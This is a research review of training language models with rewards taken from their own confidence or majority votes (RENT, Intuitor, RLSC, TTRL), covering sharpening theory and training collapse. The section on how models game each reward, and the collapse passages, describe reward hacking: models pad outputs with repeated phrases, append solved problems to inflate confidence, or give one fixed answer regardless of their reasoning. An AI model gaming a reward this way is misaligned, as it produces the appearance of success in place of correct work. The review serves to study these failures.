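Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward low average entropy, using the formula given earlier for a confidence reward. They call the method RENT. A close relative, EM-RL, comes from Agarwal and colleagues. The survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, gives its two forms as

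$$r_{\text{token}}(y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H_t,\qquad r_{\text{sequence}}(y)=\log p(y\mid x).$$

Neither of these rewards is divided by the length of the output, so every additional token the model is at all uncertain about lowers the reward. Both therefore favour short outputs, other things being equal. According to Yang and colleagues, such rewards are informative only if the model already gives a useful amount of probability to good solutions and its confidence correlates with correctness on the questions at hand.

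Zhao and colleagues use a score called self-certainty in their method, Intuitor. It measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$, in which all tokens in the vocabulary $V$ are equally likely:

$$r(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(U\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)=-\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v\in V}\log\bigl(|V|\;p(v\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)$$

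KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Here it gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, however unlikely. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a self-certainty of about 2.1. If the top token stays at 97% and the rest become 2.98%, 0.01% and 0.01%, self-certainty almost doubles to 4.1, while entropy only falls from 0.17 to 0.14. So self-certainty depends heavily on how low the probabilities of unlikely tokens are. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long outputs than entropy.

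RLSC, from Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, aims to maximize the chance that two independent samples are identical:

$$F=\sum_y p(y\mid x)^2$$

The score $F$ is the same kind of sum as a perfectly calibrated model's sampling accuracy, but it is taken over whole outputs rather than answers. If it were taken over answers, a calibrated model's score would equal its accuracy at the start of training, and the two would then diverge. For example, if a model has 75% confidence in one of two answers and training moves all the probability to that answer, $F$ rises from 0.625 to 1, but accuracy rises only from 0.625 to 0.75.

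In practice RLSC adjusts the model to reduce the loss

$$L=-\sum_y\bigl(p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)+\alpha\bigr)\log p(y\mid x),$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is a frozen copy of the model and the sum runs over its samples. The constant $\alpha$, for example 0.1, is there to stabilize training, but with long outputs it probably does most of the work. An output of 500 tokens at 99% each has a total probability of about 0.7%, far below 0.1, so all the samples get nearly the same weight whatever the model's confidence in them.

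Other methods look at the answer. In RLSF, van Niekerk and colleagues locate the $M$ tokens of the final answer and average the gap between the most likely token and the runner-up:

$$c=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(p_i^{(1)}-p_i^{(2)}\bigr)$$

Here $p_i^{(1)}$ and $p_i^{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities at the $i$-th answer token. To get varied solutions to a question, the method starts one solution from each of the ten most likely first tokens, and the model continues each by always choosing its most likely next token. The method then ranks the ten solutions by $c$ and uses the ranking to train either a separate reward model, much as one would with human preferences, or the language model itself.

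Jang and colleagues also want to know whether the reasoning is sound. Their method, CORE-PO, asks the model whether the reasoning $r$ is correct and whether the answer $a$ is correct given that reasoning, and multiplies the two P(True) values:

$$C(r,a\mid x)=C(r\mid x)\;C(a\mid x,r)$$

The model can judge the reasoning all at once, or it can judge each statement separately and the method averages the results. Training then makes the higher-scoring of two sampled outputs more likely relative to the other. Jang and colleagues chose to check the reasoning because of an experiment on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They had another model, o4-mini, mark the reasoning of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. When the samples agreed strongly on an answer, the reasoning was often wrong even though the answer was right. Rewarding agreement would reinforce that faulty reasoning, and so would rewarding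 answers that match an answer key.

The majority vote in TTRL, Zuo and colleagues' method, is the coarsest of these measures because it treats a 90% consensus and a 30% plurality alike. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* instead groups answers that mean the same thing and rewards each in proportion to the size of its group.

### The supervised counterpart

The same idea has appeared in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from answers that someone else has written. The usual loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, and its gradient is

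$$-\nabla\log p=-\frac1p\,\nabla p.$$

The factor $1/p$ gives the largest boost to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies the loss by $p$, treated as a constant, leaving a gradient of $-\nabla p$. The model then learns relatively more from the parts of the written answer to which it already gave high probability. The model's probabilities determine how much it learns from each token, but unlike with a confidence reward, the text itself comes from outside the model.

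On five mathematics benchmarks, the method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9% to 31.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 18.0%. Weighting each answer by the probability of the entire text left the score almost unchanged at 15.8%, because those probabilities were too small to be useful. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, the method lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 30.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 36.6%.

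There is a good explanation for this split in the work of Li, Qiu and colleagues. Favouring likely tokens helps when the model already predicts text on the subject well and hurts when it doesn't, as the formula for $h$ would also lead us to expect. Before training, the researchers measured the average probability that a model gave to the tokens in the training text. It was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, about 0.5 on medical reasoning, and about 0.01 on puzzles that pretraining had not covered. In mathematics, favouring likely tokens averaged 36.5%, against 22.7% for the ordinary loss. Ignoring every token with a probability below 0.2 did as well or better, at 38.2%. On medical questions the choice made almost no difference, and on the puzzles the ordinary loss did better.

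It also seems to matter which model's probabilities set the weights. *PriFT* (2026) compares weights from a frozen pretrained model with weights from the model in training, and finds that the frozen model gives better results. When the weights came from the model in training, it pushed initially likely tokens towards certainty, while initially unlikely tokens stayed unlikely. A confidence reward normally comes from the model in training.

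### Early results

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested RENT on six instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The five benchmarks were GSM8K, GPQA and three sets of competition mathematics (MATH500, AMC and AIME). They trained each model separately on each benchmark, without showing it the answers, and drew five samples per question.

A model can lose marks just by failing to put its answer where the marking program looks for it. To check for this, the researchers also trained each model with a reward for correct formatting alone. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

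| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| MATH500 | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 |
| AMC | 0.423 | 0.458 | 0.518 |
| AIME | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.270 |
| GPQA | 0.311 | 0.338 | 0.365 |

Accuracy on AIME more than doubled, and formatting accounts for less than a third of the rise. Across all six models and five benchmarks, RENT beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons. This is decent evidence that rewarding confidence does more than improve formatting.

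The evidence that the improvement carries over to new questions is much weaker. On four of the five benchmarks, the models trained on the same questions they were later tested on. This suits the stated purpose of adapting a model to the questions at hand, but it doesn't show whether the model has become better at mathematics in general. Only GSM8K had a separate test set, and there RENT beat the format reward for three of the six models. One gain was large (Mistral reached 0.492, against 0.393), but the other two were one percentage point or less. Most of these models already scored above 85% on GSM8K, though, so they had little room to improve.

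Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared RENT with other rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. RENT averaged 0.577 over the five benchmarks, against 0.559 for a majority vote and 0.555 for Intuitor. Its lead over the majority vote comes entirely from AIME, which has only 30 problems. Without AIME, the majority vote is very slightly ahead. More surprisingly, a reward that was 0 or 1 at random averaged 0.528, the same as the format reward. The untrained model averaged 0.502, so the random reward produced about a third of RENT's improvement on this model without using any information about confidence.

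Zhao and colleagues used a better design for testing transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on different questions:

| Training signal | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.673 | 0.544 | 0.093 | 0.236 |
| Answer key | 0.826 | 0.636 | 0.085 | 0.341 |
| Majority vote | 0.820 | 0.636 | 0.086 | 0.299 |
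| Self-certainty | 0.792 | 0.612 | 0.153 | 0.416 |

In mathematics, rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well as rewarding answers that matched the answer key, and rewarding agreement with the majority vote came closer still. Self-certainty did best on the two programming benchmarks, although the training included no programming. One possible reason is that the score covers the whole written solution, so rewarding it can improve how the model works through problems in general.

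Some of the gains in this literature start from models that barely functioned. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K after training with self-certainty, but the untrained model had been producing repetitive text, so its 0.2% score almost certainly understates its ability to do primary-school math. *Confidence Is All You Need* reports a rise from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after at most 20 training steps on AIME problems, and notes that the original model "often fails to function properly" under direct evaluation. The same paper's gain on AIME itself, from 13.3% to 26.7%, amounts to four more problems solved out of 30. The smaller model in that study fell from 19.2% to 15.8% on GPQA.

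The gains are smaller when the starting model works properly. Jang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on separate questions. Its accuracy rose from 89.1% to 92.2% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 45.4% to 49.6% on the hardest MATH problems. Training on agreement among answers, without checking the reasoning, gave 91.0% and 49.6%. On the same MATH problems, the original model reached 54.6% when it took the most common of eight answers, a gain more than twice as large as the gain from training.

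### Ranking answers to the same question

Calibration compares answers across different questions, but these methods compare trajectories for the same question, because the update subtracts the average score for that question. Anything all the trajectories have in common cancels out, including whether the question is easy.

The gap matters little for a majority vote, because the vote rewards the answer with the largest share of the samples and the gain formula is written in terms of those same shares. The vote will still pick a wrong answer on some questions. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the correct answer isn't always the most frequent one, especially on complex reasoning tasks, where the majority may share a systematic mistake.

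Methods that score single trajectories have a bigger problem. Suppose a model produces ten trajectories for an easy question and ten for a hard one, and its confidence in each is either 70% or 50%.

| Question | Trajectories with 70% confidence | Trajectories with 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 of 8 right | 2 of 2 right |
| Hard | 0 of 2 right | 3 of 8 right |
| Both | 7 of 10 right | 5 of 10 right |

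This model is perfectly calibrated. Over the whole set, its confidence also ranks right answers above wrong ones somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60. But within each question, the less confident trajectories are right more often. If confidence is the reward, the two correct trajectories with 50% confidence on the easy question get an advantage of $-2$, and the two wrong trajectories with 70% confidence on the hard question get $+2$. Training would push the model towards wrong answers on both questions.

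A standard identity shows where the trouble lies. Let $c$ be the confidence in a trajectory, and let $k$ be 1 if the trajectory is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their covariance is positive when the two tend to rise together, and it splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,k)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_x\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(c,k\mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{within questions}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_x\bigl(\mathbb E[c\mid x],\,\mathbb E[k\mid x]\bigr)}_{\text{between questions}}$$

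Under perfect calibration, the total covariance between confidence and correctness equals the variance of $c$, but calibration does not determine how much of it lies within questions and how much between them. In the example, the total is 0.010, made up of $-0.008$ within questions and $+0.018$ between them. A small training step on one question changes accuracy roughly in proportion to the covariance within that question. The covariance between questions does not contribute to this change, though it may account for all of the apparent link between confidence and correctness.

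The argument therefore also depends on discrimination within a question, meaning that correct trajectories tend to score higher than incorrect ones for the same question. Neither calibration nor discrimination within a question implies the other, and the model in the example is calibrated but lacks this discrimination.

The property is less safe to assume when the score covers tokens instead of answers. In a solution of several hundred tokens, the final answer may take up only three or four, so most of the average reflects how predictable the rest of the writing is. Yang and colleagues warn that neither the probability of a sequence nor its entropy should be treated as a probability of being correct without further calibration. The 2022 study did not test whether either measure was calibrated.

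Prabhudesai and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their score tracks correctness. First, confidence and accuracy rose together during training. This is weak support because the training raises confidence by design, so any other cause of rising accuracy would produce the same pair of curves. Second, they measured the correlation between low entropy and accuracy before training, on three datasets and for several choices of tokens. Most of the correlations were positive, and they were much higher for the last part of the response than for the first.

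This is more useful, but the researchers report the correlations for whole datasets. Easy questions tend to get responses that are both confident and correct, so a positive correlation could come largely from differences in difficulty between questions.

An inconsistency in Prabhudesai and colleagues' paper complicates the general argument. They write in the introduction that the final answer's tokens are the most strongly linked to accuracy, but they found a low correlation for those tokens in their own comparison. They conclude that a model's confidence in its answer tokens is poorly calibrated. This is probably because the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the model is nearly certain of the answer whether the reasoning was good or bad. RLSF relies on these same tokens, although it measures them differently.

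Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence could cause RENT to "fail catastrophically", but they still infer from the overall gains that the models are generally well calibrated. That doesn't follow, because accuracy can rise even if every confidence figure is far too high, as long as confidence ranks the answers to each question well enough.

Better evidence comes from experiments in which a model picks among its own answers to the same question. Van Niekerk and colleagues had models, with no extra training, give the most confident of ten solutions instead of their usual one. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 58.5% for a Qwen2.5 model and from 85.6% to 89.2% for Gemma 2. On MultiArith, an easier arithmetic dataset, it fell from 79.4% to 77.8% for Qwen and rose slightly for Gemma. Jang and colleagues used P(True) to choose among eight samples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy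 on the hardest MATH problems rose from 45.4% to 55.0%, about as high as with voting. So these models can often use their confidence to pick a better answer, at least in mathematics.

The Qwen model in van Niekerk and colleagues' study was poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 43% on GSM8K, but choosing its most confident answer still improved its accuracy. Training it on the confidence ranking with a reward model then raised accuracy to 58.6%, which was no better than choosing among ten answers but needed only one answer per question. When the researchers skipped the reward model and trained directly on the preferences from the ranking, accuracy fell for both models on both sets of questions.

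All these selection tests use models that have not yet been trained with confidence as a reward. A ranking that works at the start may stop working as training changes the model. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier studies found collapse and that there is still no formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable.

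## The case that such training only amplifies existing beliefs

Before any training on confidence, a model can often use its confidence to pick the better of its own answers. He et al. studied what happens when that confidence becomes the reward. They argue that, in the long run, every reward computed from a model's own probabilities moves probability towards the outputs the model favoured at the start, an effect they call sharpening. Sharpening raises accuracy where the model's confidence matches correctness, but entrenches errors where it doesn't.

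The argument applies to majority votes as well as confidence scores. It does not apply to rewards from outside the model, such as the result of running a program or checking a formal proof, because those do not depend on what the model already believes.

### Deriving the update

He and colleagues begin with a standard objective in reinforcement learning. The aim is to find the model $\pi$ that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

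$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward stays fixed, the best possible model has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a majority-vote reward, the exponential is $e^{1/\beta}$ for trajectories that end in the most common answer and 1 for the rest. Let $p$ be the total probability of the majority answer before the update and $p'$ its probability afterwards. Then

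$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$ that factor is about 2.72. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 60%:

| Full updates | Odds of the majority answer | Its probability | Accuracy if it is right | Accuracy if it is wrong |
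|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 30.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The last two columns differ only in which answer is right, which the formula doesn't take into account. A calibrated model's average accuracy over many questions of this kind still rises from 52% to about 59% after three updates, because the answer it favours is right on 60% of them. But on the other 40%, it goes from a 60:40 split to near certainty in the wrong answer.

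Other rewards give similar formulas. If the reward is the average log-probability of the tokens, the best model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/(\beta|y|)}.$$

Among outputs of the same length, this is the temperature formula with a temperature below 1.

The claim that all such rewards sharpen is less firmly established than the result for votes. He and colleagues prove convergence only for the majority vote. For most other rewards, they sketch a proof that assumes a more probable output always earns a higher reward. They acknowledge that self-certainty lacks this property, and any reward averaged over tokens lacks it too. For example, an output of two tokens at 70% each has a probability of 49%, while one of ten tokens at 90% each has a probability of 35%. The longer output is less probable but has the higher average. This exception matters in practice because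 models learn to exploit it.

### The convergence theorem

Repeating the update raises the odds of the majority answer without limit. He et al. prove that, under two assumptions, the probability of that answer converges to 1, and its distance from 1 shrinks by a constant factor each round. The model therefore ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start.

The first assumption is that the majority answer never changes. The second concerns the size of the updates. Actual training takes small gradient steps, each of which covers only a fraction $\eta_k$ of the distance to the ideal value $p^*_{k+1}$:

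$$p_{k+1}=p_k+\eta_k\,\bigl(p^*_{k+1}-p_k\bigr)$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the first update in the example takes the probability from 0.60 to 0.62 instead of 0.80. The theorem as stated assumes only that $p$ rises every round, which isn't enough because $p$ could keep rising and still level off at 0.7. The proof fixes this with the added assumption that $\eta_k$ never falls below some positive minimum. The gap then shrinks more slowly than the theorem's factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ implies, because that factor applies only to full updates.

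Real updates probably stop meeting this stronger assumption as $p$ approaches 1. At $p=0.99$, eight samples all agree 92% of the time, and a unanimous vote produces no update. This makes little practical difference, because the other answers by then have a combined probability of only 1%.

The proof also treats the penalty differently, because it moves the reference model forward after every round. With a fixed reference model, sharpening would stop after the equivalent of one full update, at 0.80 in the example. In practice this limit is very weak. He and colleagues ran most of their experiments without any penalty, and at the value they did try, $\beta=0.005$, the odds can still grow by a factor of $e^{200}$.

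To check the theorem, they trained on four problems from MATH500, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The most common answer to each problem stayed the same throughout training, while its share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. So training can take an answer that a model gives 7% of the time and make the model give it 99% of the time, as long as every other answer starts out rarer.

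Ordinary runs use far fewer samples, which makes the first assumption less reliable. With eight samples and two possible answers, an answer with a 60% chance of being sampled loses the vote 17% of the time and ties 23% of the time. When the most likely answer has only a 7% chance, luck must play a large part in which answer wins the early votes.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem, like the earlier formulas, treats each question in isolation. It therefore can't explain why some real training runs have ended well above the accuracy of the original model's majority vote and others far below it.

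### Early gains, then collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition math problems. One run checked answers against an answer key, and the other checked them against a majority vote among eight samples. They tested the models on three other competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023) and drew 32 solutions per problem.

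At first the vote reward did as well as the answer key on all three tests, or slightly better. Then the model collapsed, and its accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. He and colleagues also tracked "reward accuracy", the share of samples that the vote and an answer key would score the same. This can stay fairly high even when the votes are wrong. For example, if the vote picks 12, the right answer is 15 and a sample answers 9, that sample scores 0 either way. Reward accuracy reaches zero only when the samples all agree on wrong answers.

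He and colleagues tried hard to tune the problem away. For each of five rewards they varied the sampling temperature, the penalty, the number of samples per question and the number of updates per batch. These are some of the results for the majority vote:

- Splitting each batch of 64 questions into 64 separate updates brought collapse within 20 steps. The later updates relied on votes from a model that had already changed.
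- With 32 samples per question, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer it stayed stable for one full pass through the data.
- A penalty of $\beta=0.005$ delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

The second result is a little surprising, because more samples make a vote more reliable, but they also make the model's most likely answer win more consistently, which speeds up the sharpening. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

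The paper concludes that collapse is a fundamental limit, not an engineering problem. The evidence is good for this model and this reward, but weaker for the claim that every such method must collapse. The paper's appendix reports that self-certainty combined with a penalty did not collapse.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had already found a similar pattern with a larger model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 samples. When the training problems came from MATH or old AIME exams, the model did about as well on separate competition problems as it did when trained with an answer key. At its peak, accuracy was roughly double the original model's. On a third training set, DAPO, performance reached about 75% of the final level achieved with an answer key, peaking after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsing. Training on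 MATH for more than two passes also eventually led to collapse.

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model responded to every prompt with some incoherent tokens and a boxed "1". This happened because perfect agreement earns the maximum reward, and the simplest way to agree on every question is to give the same answer to all of them.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. After 846 steps, the model correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and on another question it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. In both cases it then gave 0 as its final answer, and it received full reward because the final answer in every other sample was also 0. The model could evidently still reason through the science, but its final answers no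 longer depended on its reasoning.

This collapse is hard to describe as the amplification of existing beliefs, because no sensible model starts out believing that the answer to every question is 0 or 1. The majority answer must have changed on nearly every question, contrary to the theorem's first assumption. The calibration argument also depends on that assumption. In the earlier formulas, a calibrated model with 90% confidence locks in mistakes on 10% of the questions, but this limit holds only while each question keeps its original majority answer. We therefore can't predict from the model's initial calibration how bad a collapse will be.

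Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the questions all move together because they share parameters. In Ding's mathematical model, training on each question reinforces the answer already favoured for that question, but also slightly shifts the preferences for the others. As long as preferences are still strengthening themselves on average, a small shift common to all the questions can grow until it overwhelms their separate preferences. The number of questions needed for collapse is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling between them. In Ding's experiment on a small Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, removing the shared direction from training prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back.

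Wrong votes also seem to contribute to collapse. One experiment in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used an answer key to find the questions where the vote was wrong, and shrank the updates from those questions almost to zero. This greatly reduced collapse across several models and tasks, and brought performance close to that of training with the answer key. The method can't be used when the correct answers are unknown.

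### How models game each reward

He and colleagues compared five rewards on the same model and data, and tuned each one separately. The failures differed a good deal.

When the reward was the probability of the whole output, responses became very short. With the two rewards averaged over tokens, the model instead learned to repeat easily predicted phrases, which raised its average. He et al. suggest that averaging would probably fix the bias towards brevity. However, one of the two rewards that led to repetition was that same average, so the fix may just replace one failure with another. Models trained with self-certainty or the majority vote as the reward declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

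Zhao and colleagues also found self-certainty more robust. It gave stable improvements, while an entropy reward and a random reward both led to catastrophic collapse. But Rahman and colleagues found that training with self-certainty collapsed in every setting they tried. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, their most robust model, collapsed after about 200 steps on mathematics.

A difference in penalty strength may explain part of this disagreement. Zhao and colleagues used $\beta=0.005$, while Rahman and colleagues used $0.001$. Self-certainty was also the only reward for which He and colleagues found that a penalty prevented collapse. The studies differ in other ways, including the learning rate, so this is only a guess.

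Zhao and colleagues found that a frozen scorer was easier to exploit than one that changes along with the model. They had the original model compute the self-certainty of the trained model's responses. At around step 100, the trained model began appending a second problem, already solved, to its answer. The extra text raised the average confidence, but responses suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scorer changed along with the model. Optimizing self-certainty directly as a loss, instead of using it to compare samples, also led to collapse.

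One reward based on the model's own judgement was more robust. He et al. trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, where the solver combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After writing an expression, the model was prompted separately to check it, and its verdict served as the reward. Reward accuracy dropped at around step 200 as the model began to exploit its own checking, then recovered, and accuracy on new puzzles kept rising. The method did much better than a reward for average log-probability. The accuracy of an instruction-tuned version of the smaller model rose from just over 60% to over 80%.

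He and colleagues count this as an external reward because checking an expression is mechanical. But the model still produces the verdict, much as it produces P(True). It might be more accurate to say that a model's judgement of its own work is a usable reward when checking is far easier than solving. Countdown is about as favourable a case as there is, and the smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

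### Where training did not collapse

He and colleagues tested how sharpening affects individual questions by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems from MATH500, each in a separate run of 100 passes. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens. Before and after each run, they checked whether the model answered correctly when it chose the most probable token at every step.

In 22 of the 25 runs, training left correctness unchanged and only made the model more certain. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. The result depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two corrected cases it was, even though the most likely response had started out wrong. These runs are the strongest evidence for the view that training amplifies existing beliefs, and they come from the setting closest to the theorem, where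 the model trains on one question at a time.

Another result from the same researchers fits the theory much less well. They trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and tested it on two other problems. The model's answers to both went from wrong to right. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training had already corrected the same two problems in the earlier experiment, so those answers were probably easy to change. Still, it shows that reinforcing a wrong answer to one question can improve the answer to another.

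Larger experiments support the same conclusion. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k, from 32 problems up to 16,384, for 600 steps each. The model did not collapse with 128 problems or fewer, but consistently did with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, training on 32 problems never led to collapse and training on 512 always did.

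To make the test as unfavourable as they could, the researchers then selected 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. In the first steps of training, one or two votes were right by luck. After 100 steps none were, and the model was consistently wrong on all 32 problems, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 went up.

He and colleagues' own account does not easily explain this result. If such training works only where confidence matches correctness, it should have failed here, because confidence was misplaced on almost every training question. They reply that confidence can still match correctness on the test questions, and that training on a small set changes the model only locally. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that after training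 on 512. That difference seems modest, given that the model trained on 32 problems never collapses and the one trained on 512 always does. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* classifies this account as one about single prompts, and instead examines whether errors cancel out across a batch.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest a simpler reason why small sets are safe. Once all the samples for a question agree, the question produces no further update. With a small set, the samples soon agree on every question and training effectively stops. A large set keeps supplying new questions on which the samples disagree, so training continues to push the model towards agreement.

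This makes it fairly safe to train directly on the questions one wants answered. He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and accuracy rose and then held steady, both on those problems and on AIME 2024. In another experiment they trained two models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and compared one sampled answer per problem with the original model's majority vote:

| Model | Original model, vote among 1,024 samples | After training, average single answer |
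|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

The larger model gained about 17 percentage points over its own vote, or roughly five problems out of 30. The test is small, but more votes would not have closed the gap, since the vote had stopped improving appreciably well before 1,024 samples. Training that only moved each question to its initial favourite answer could not have produced this gain. Shafayat and colleagues also found that training on test questions improved on the original vote, though they describe the improvements as relatively limited.

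So "amplification" describes single questions well, but it leaves out how training on one question changes the answers to others. Those changes account for both the best and the worst results in this literature.

### The model collapse step

Some models can be trained this way for much longer than others before they fail. When trained on DAPO-17k with majority votes, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no reward accuracy left by step 200. A Qwen model of the same size that was first trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout.

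He et al. propose using this as a measurement. They define the model collapse step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. They reason that if a model's confidence matches correctness well, its votes will stay useful for longer, so a late collapse indicates a good starting point for further training.

The measure was tested on seven models from three families. With settings chosen to cause collapse quickly, three models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted between 112 and 195. The models that lasted longer also gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with an answer key. The measure predicted those gains at least as well as the usual alternative of checking how often at least one of many samples is correct. It also used less than a fifth of the tokens needed for full training.

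There are some problems with it. Seven models that fall into two clusters don't establish much of a correlation. He and colleagues also present the measure as one that needs no answer key, but reward accuracy compares the vote's scores with those of an answer key, so their definition does require one. (A sudden jump in the vote reward could perhaps serve as a substitute.)

It is also unclear how far the collapse step measures the match between confidence and correctness. In Ding's simulations, models that started out confident did not collapse, so the step may partly reflect how confident a model is, whether or not it is right. The effect of model size is also puzzling, because Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated, yet in He and colleagues' experiments larger models collapsed sooner. Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter model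 based on Llama collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter version.

Rahman and colleagues also conclude that the outcome depends largely on the starting model, but they point to a different property. In their experiments, majority-vote training helped only the Qwen models specialized in mathematics. They had another language model judge whether each response's reasoning supported its final answer. The Llama model, which did badly in training, gave reasoning that supported its mathematics answers much less often, even when those answers were correct.

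To test whether this could be changed, they gave Llama3.2-3B further pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 examples of fully written-out reasoning. The model then improved with a majority-vote reward. It did not improve when the examples contained only the final solutions, without the reasoning. This supports the view that such training builds on what the model has already learned. It also suggests that the quality of the reasoning matters, and calibration of the final answers doesn't measure that quality.

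### Stopping before the collapse

One reply is that training can stop before the model collapses. The gains come early, so developers can stop while accuracy is still high, or use a training set too small to cause a collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues provide most of the evidence for this reply. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was close to its best at the same point. In another experiment, they trained a model only on the easiest third of DAPO. The model did not collapse in three passes through the data, and it performed about as well as a model trained on all of DAPO with an answer key. They could also identify the easy questions without an answer key by choosing those on which the original model's votes agreed most. This supports the use of confidence, since the questions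 on which the model was highly confident turned out to be the safe ones to train on.

They also tried taking the votes before training. The original model voted once on each question, and training used those answers as the answer key. Training remained stable and performed about as well as with live votes. Rahman and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the correct answers to some questions with the model's own most common wrong answers. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with 70% of the answers replaced, whereas the Llama models got worse results once the share reached 50%.

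Together these experiments suggest that changing the target during training does more damage than using a wrong one. With fixed answers, a model gains nothing by answering 0 to everything. Zhao and colleagues' frozen scorer failed because it graded the whole text, so the model could add whatever raised its score. A fixed final answer is much harder to game, but training on one can still fail. When He and colleagues made 1,024 updates from a single round of samples and votes, accuracy on all three competition tests dropped to zero. Shafayat and colleagues fixed only the answers and kept drawing new samples from the current model, which probably explains the difference in results.

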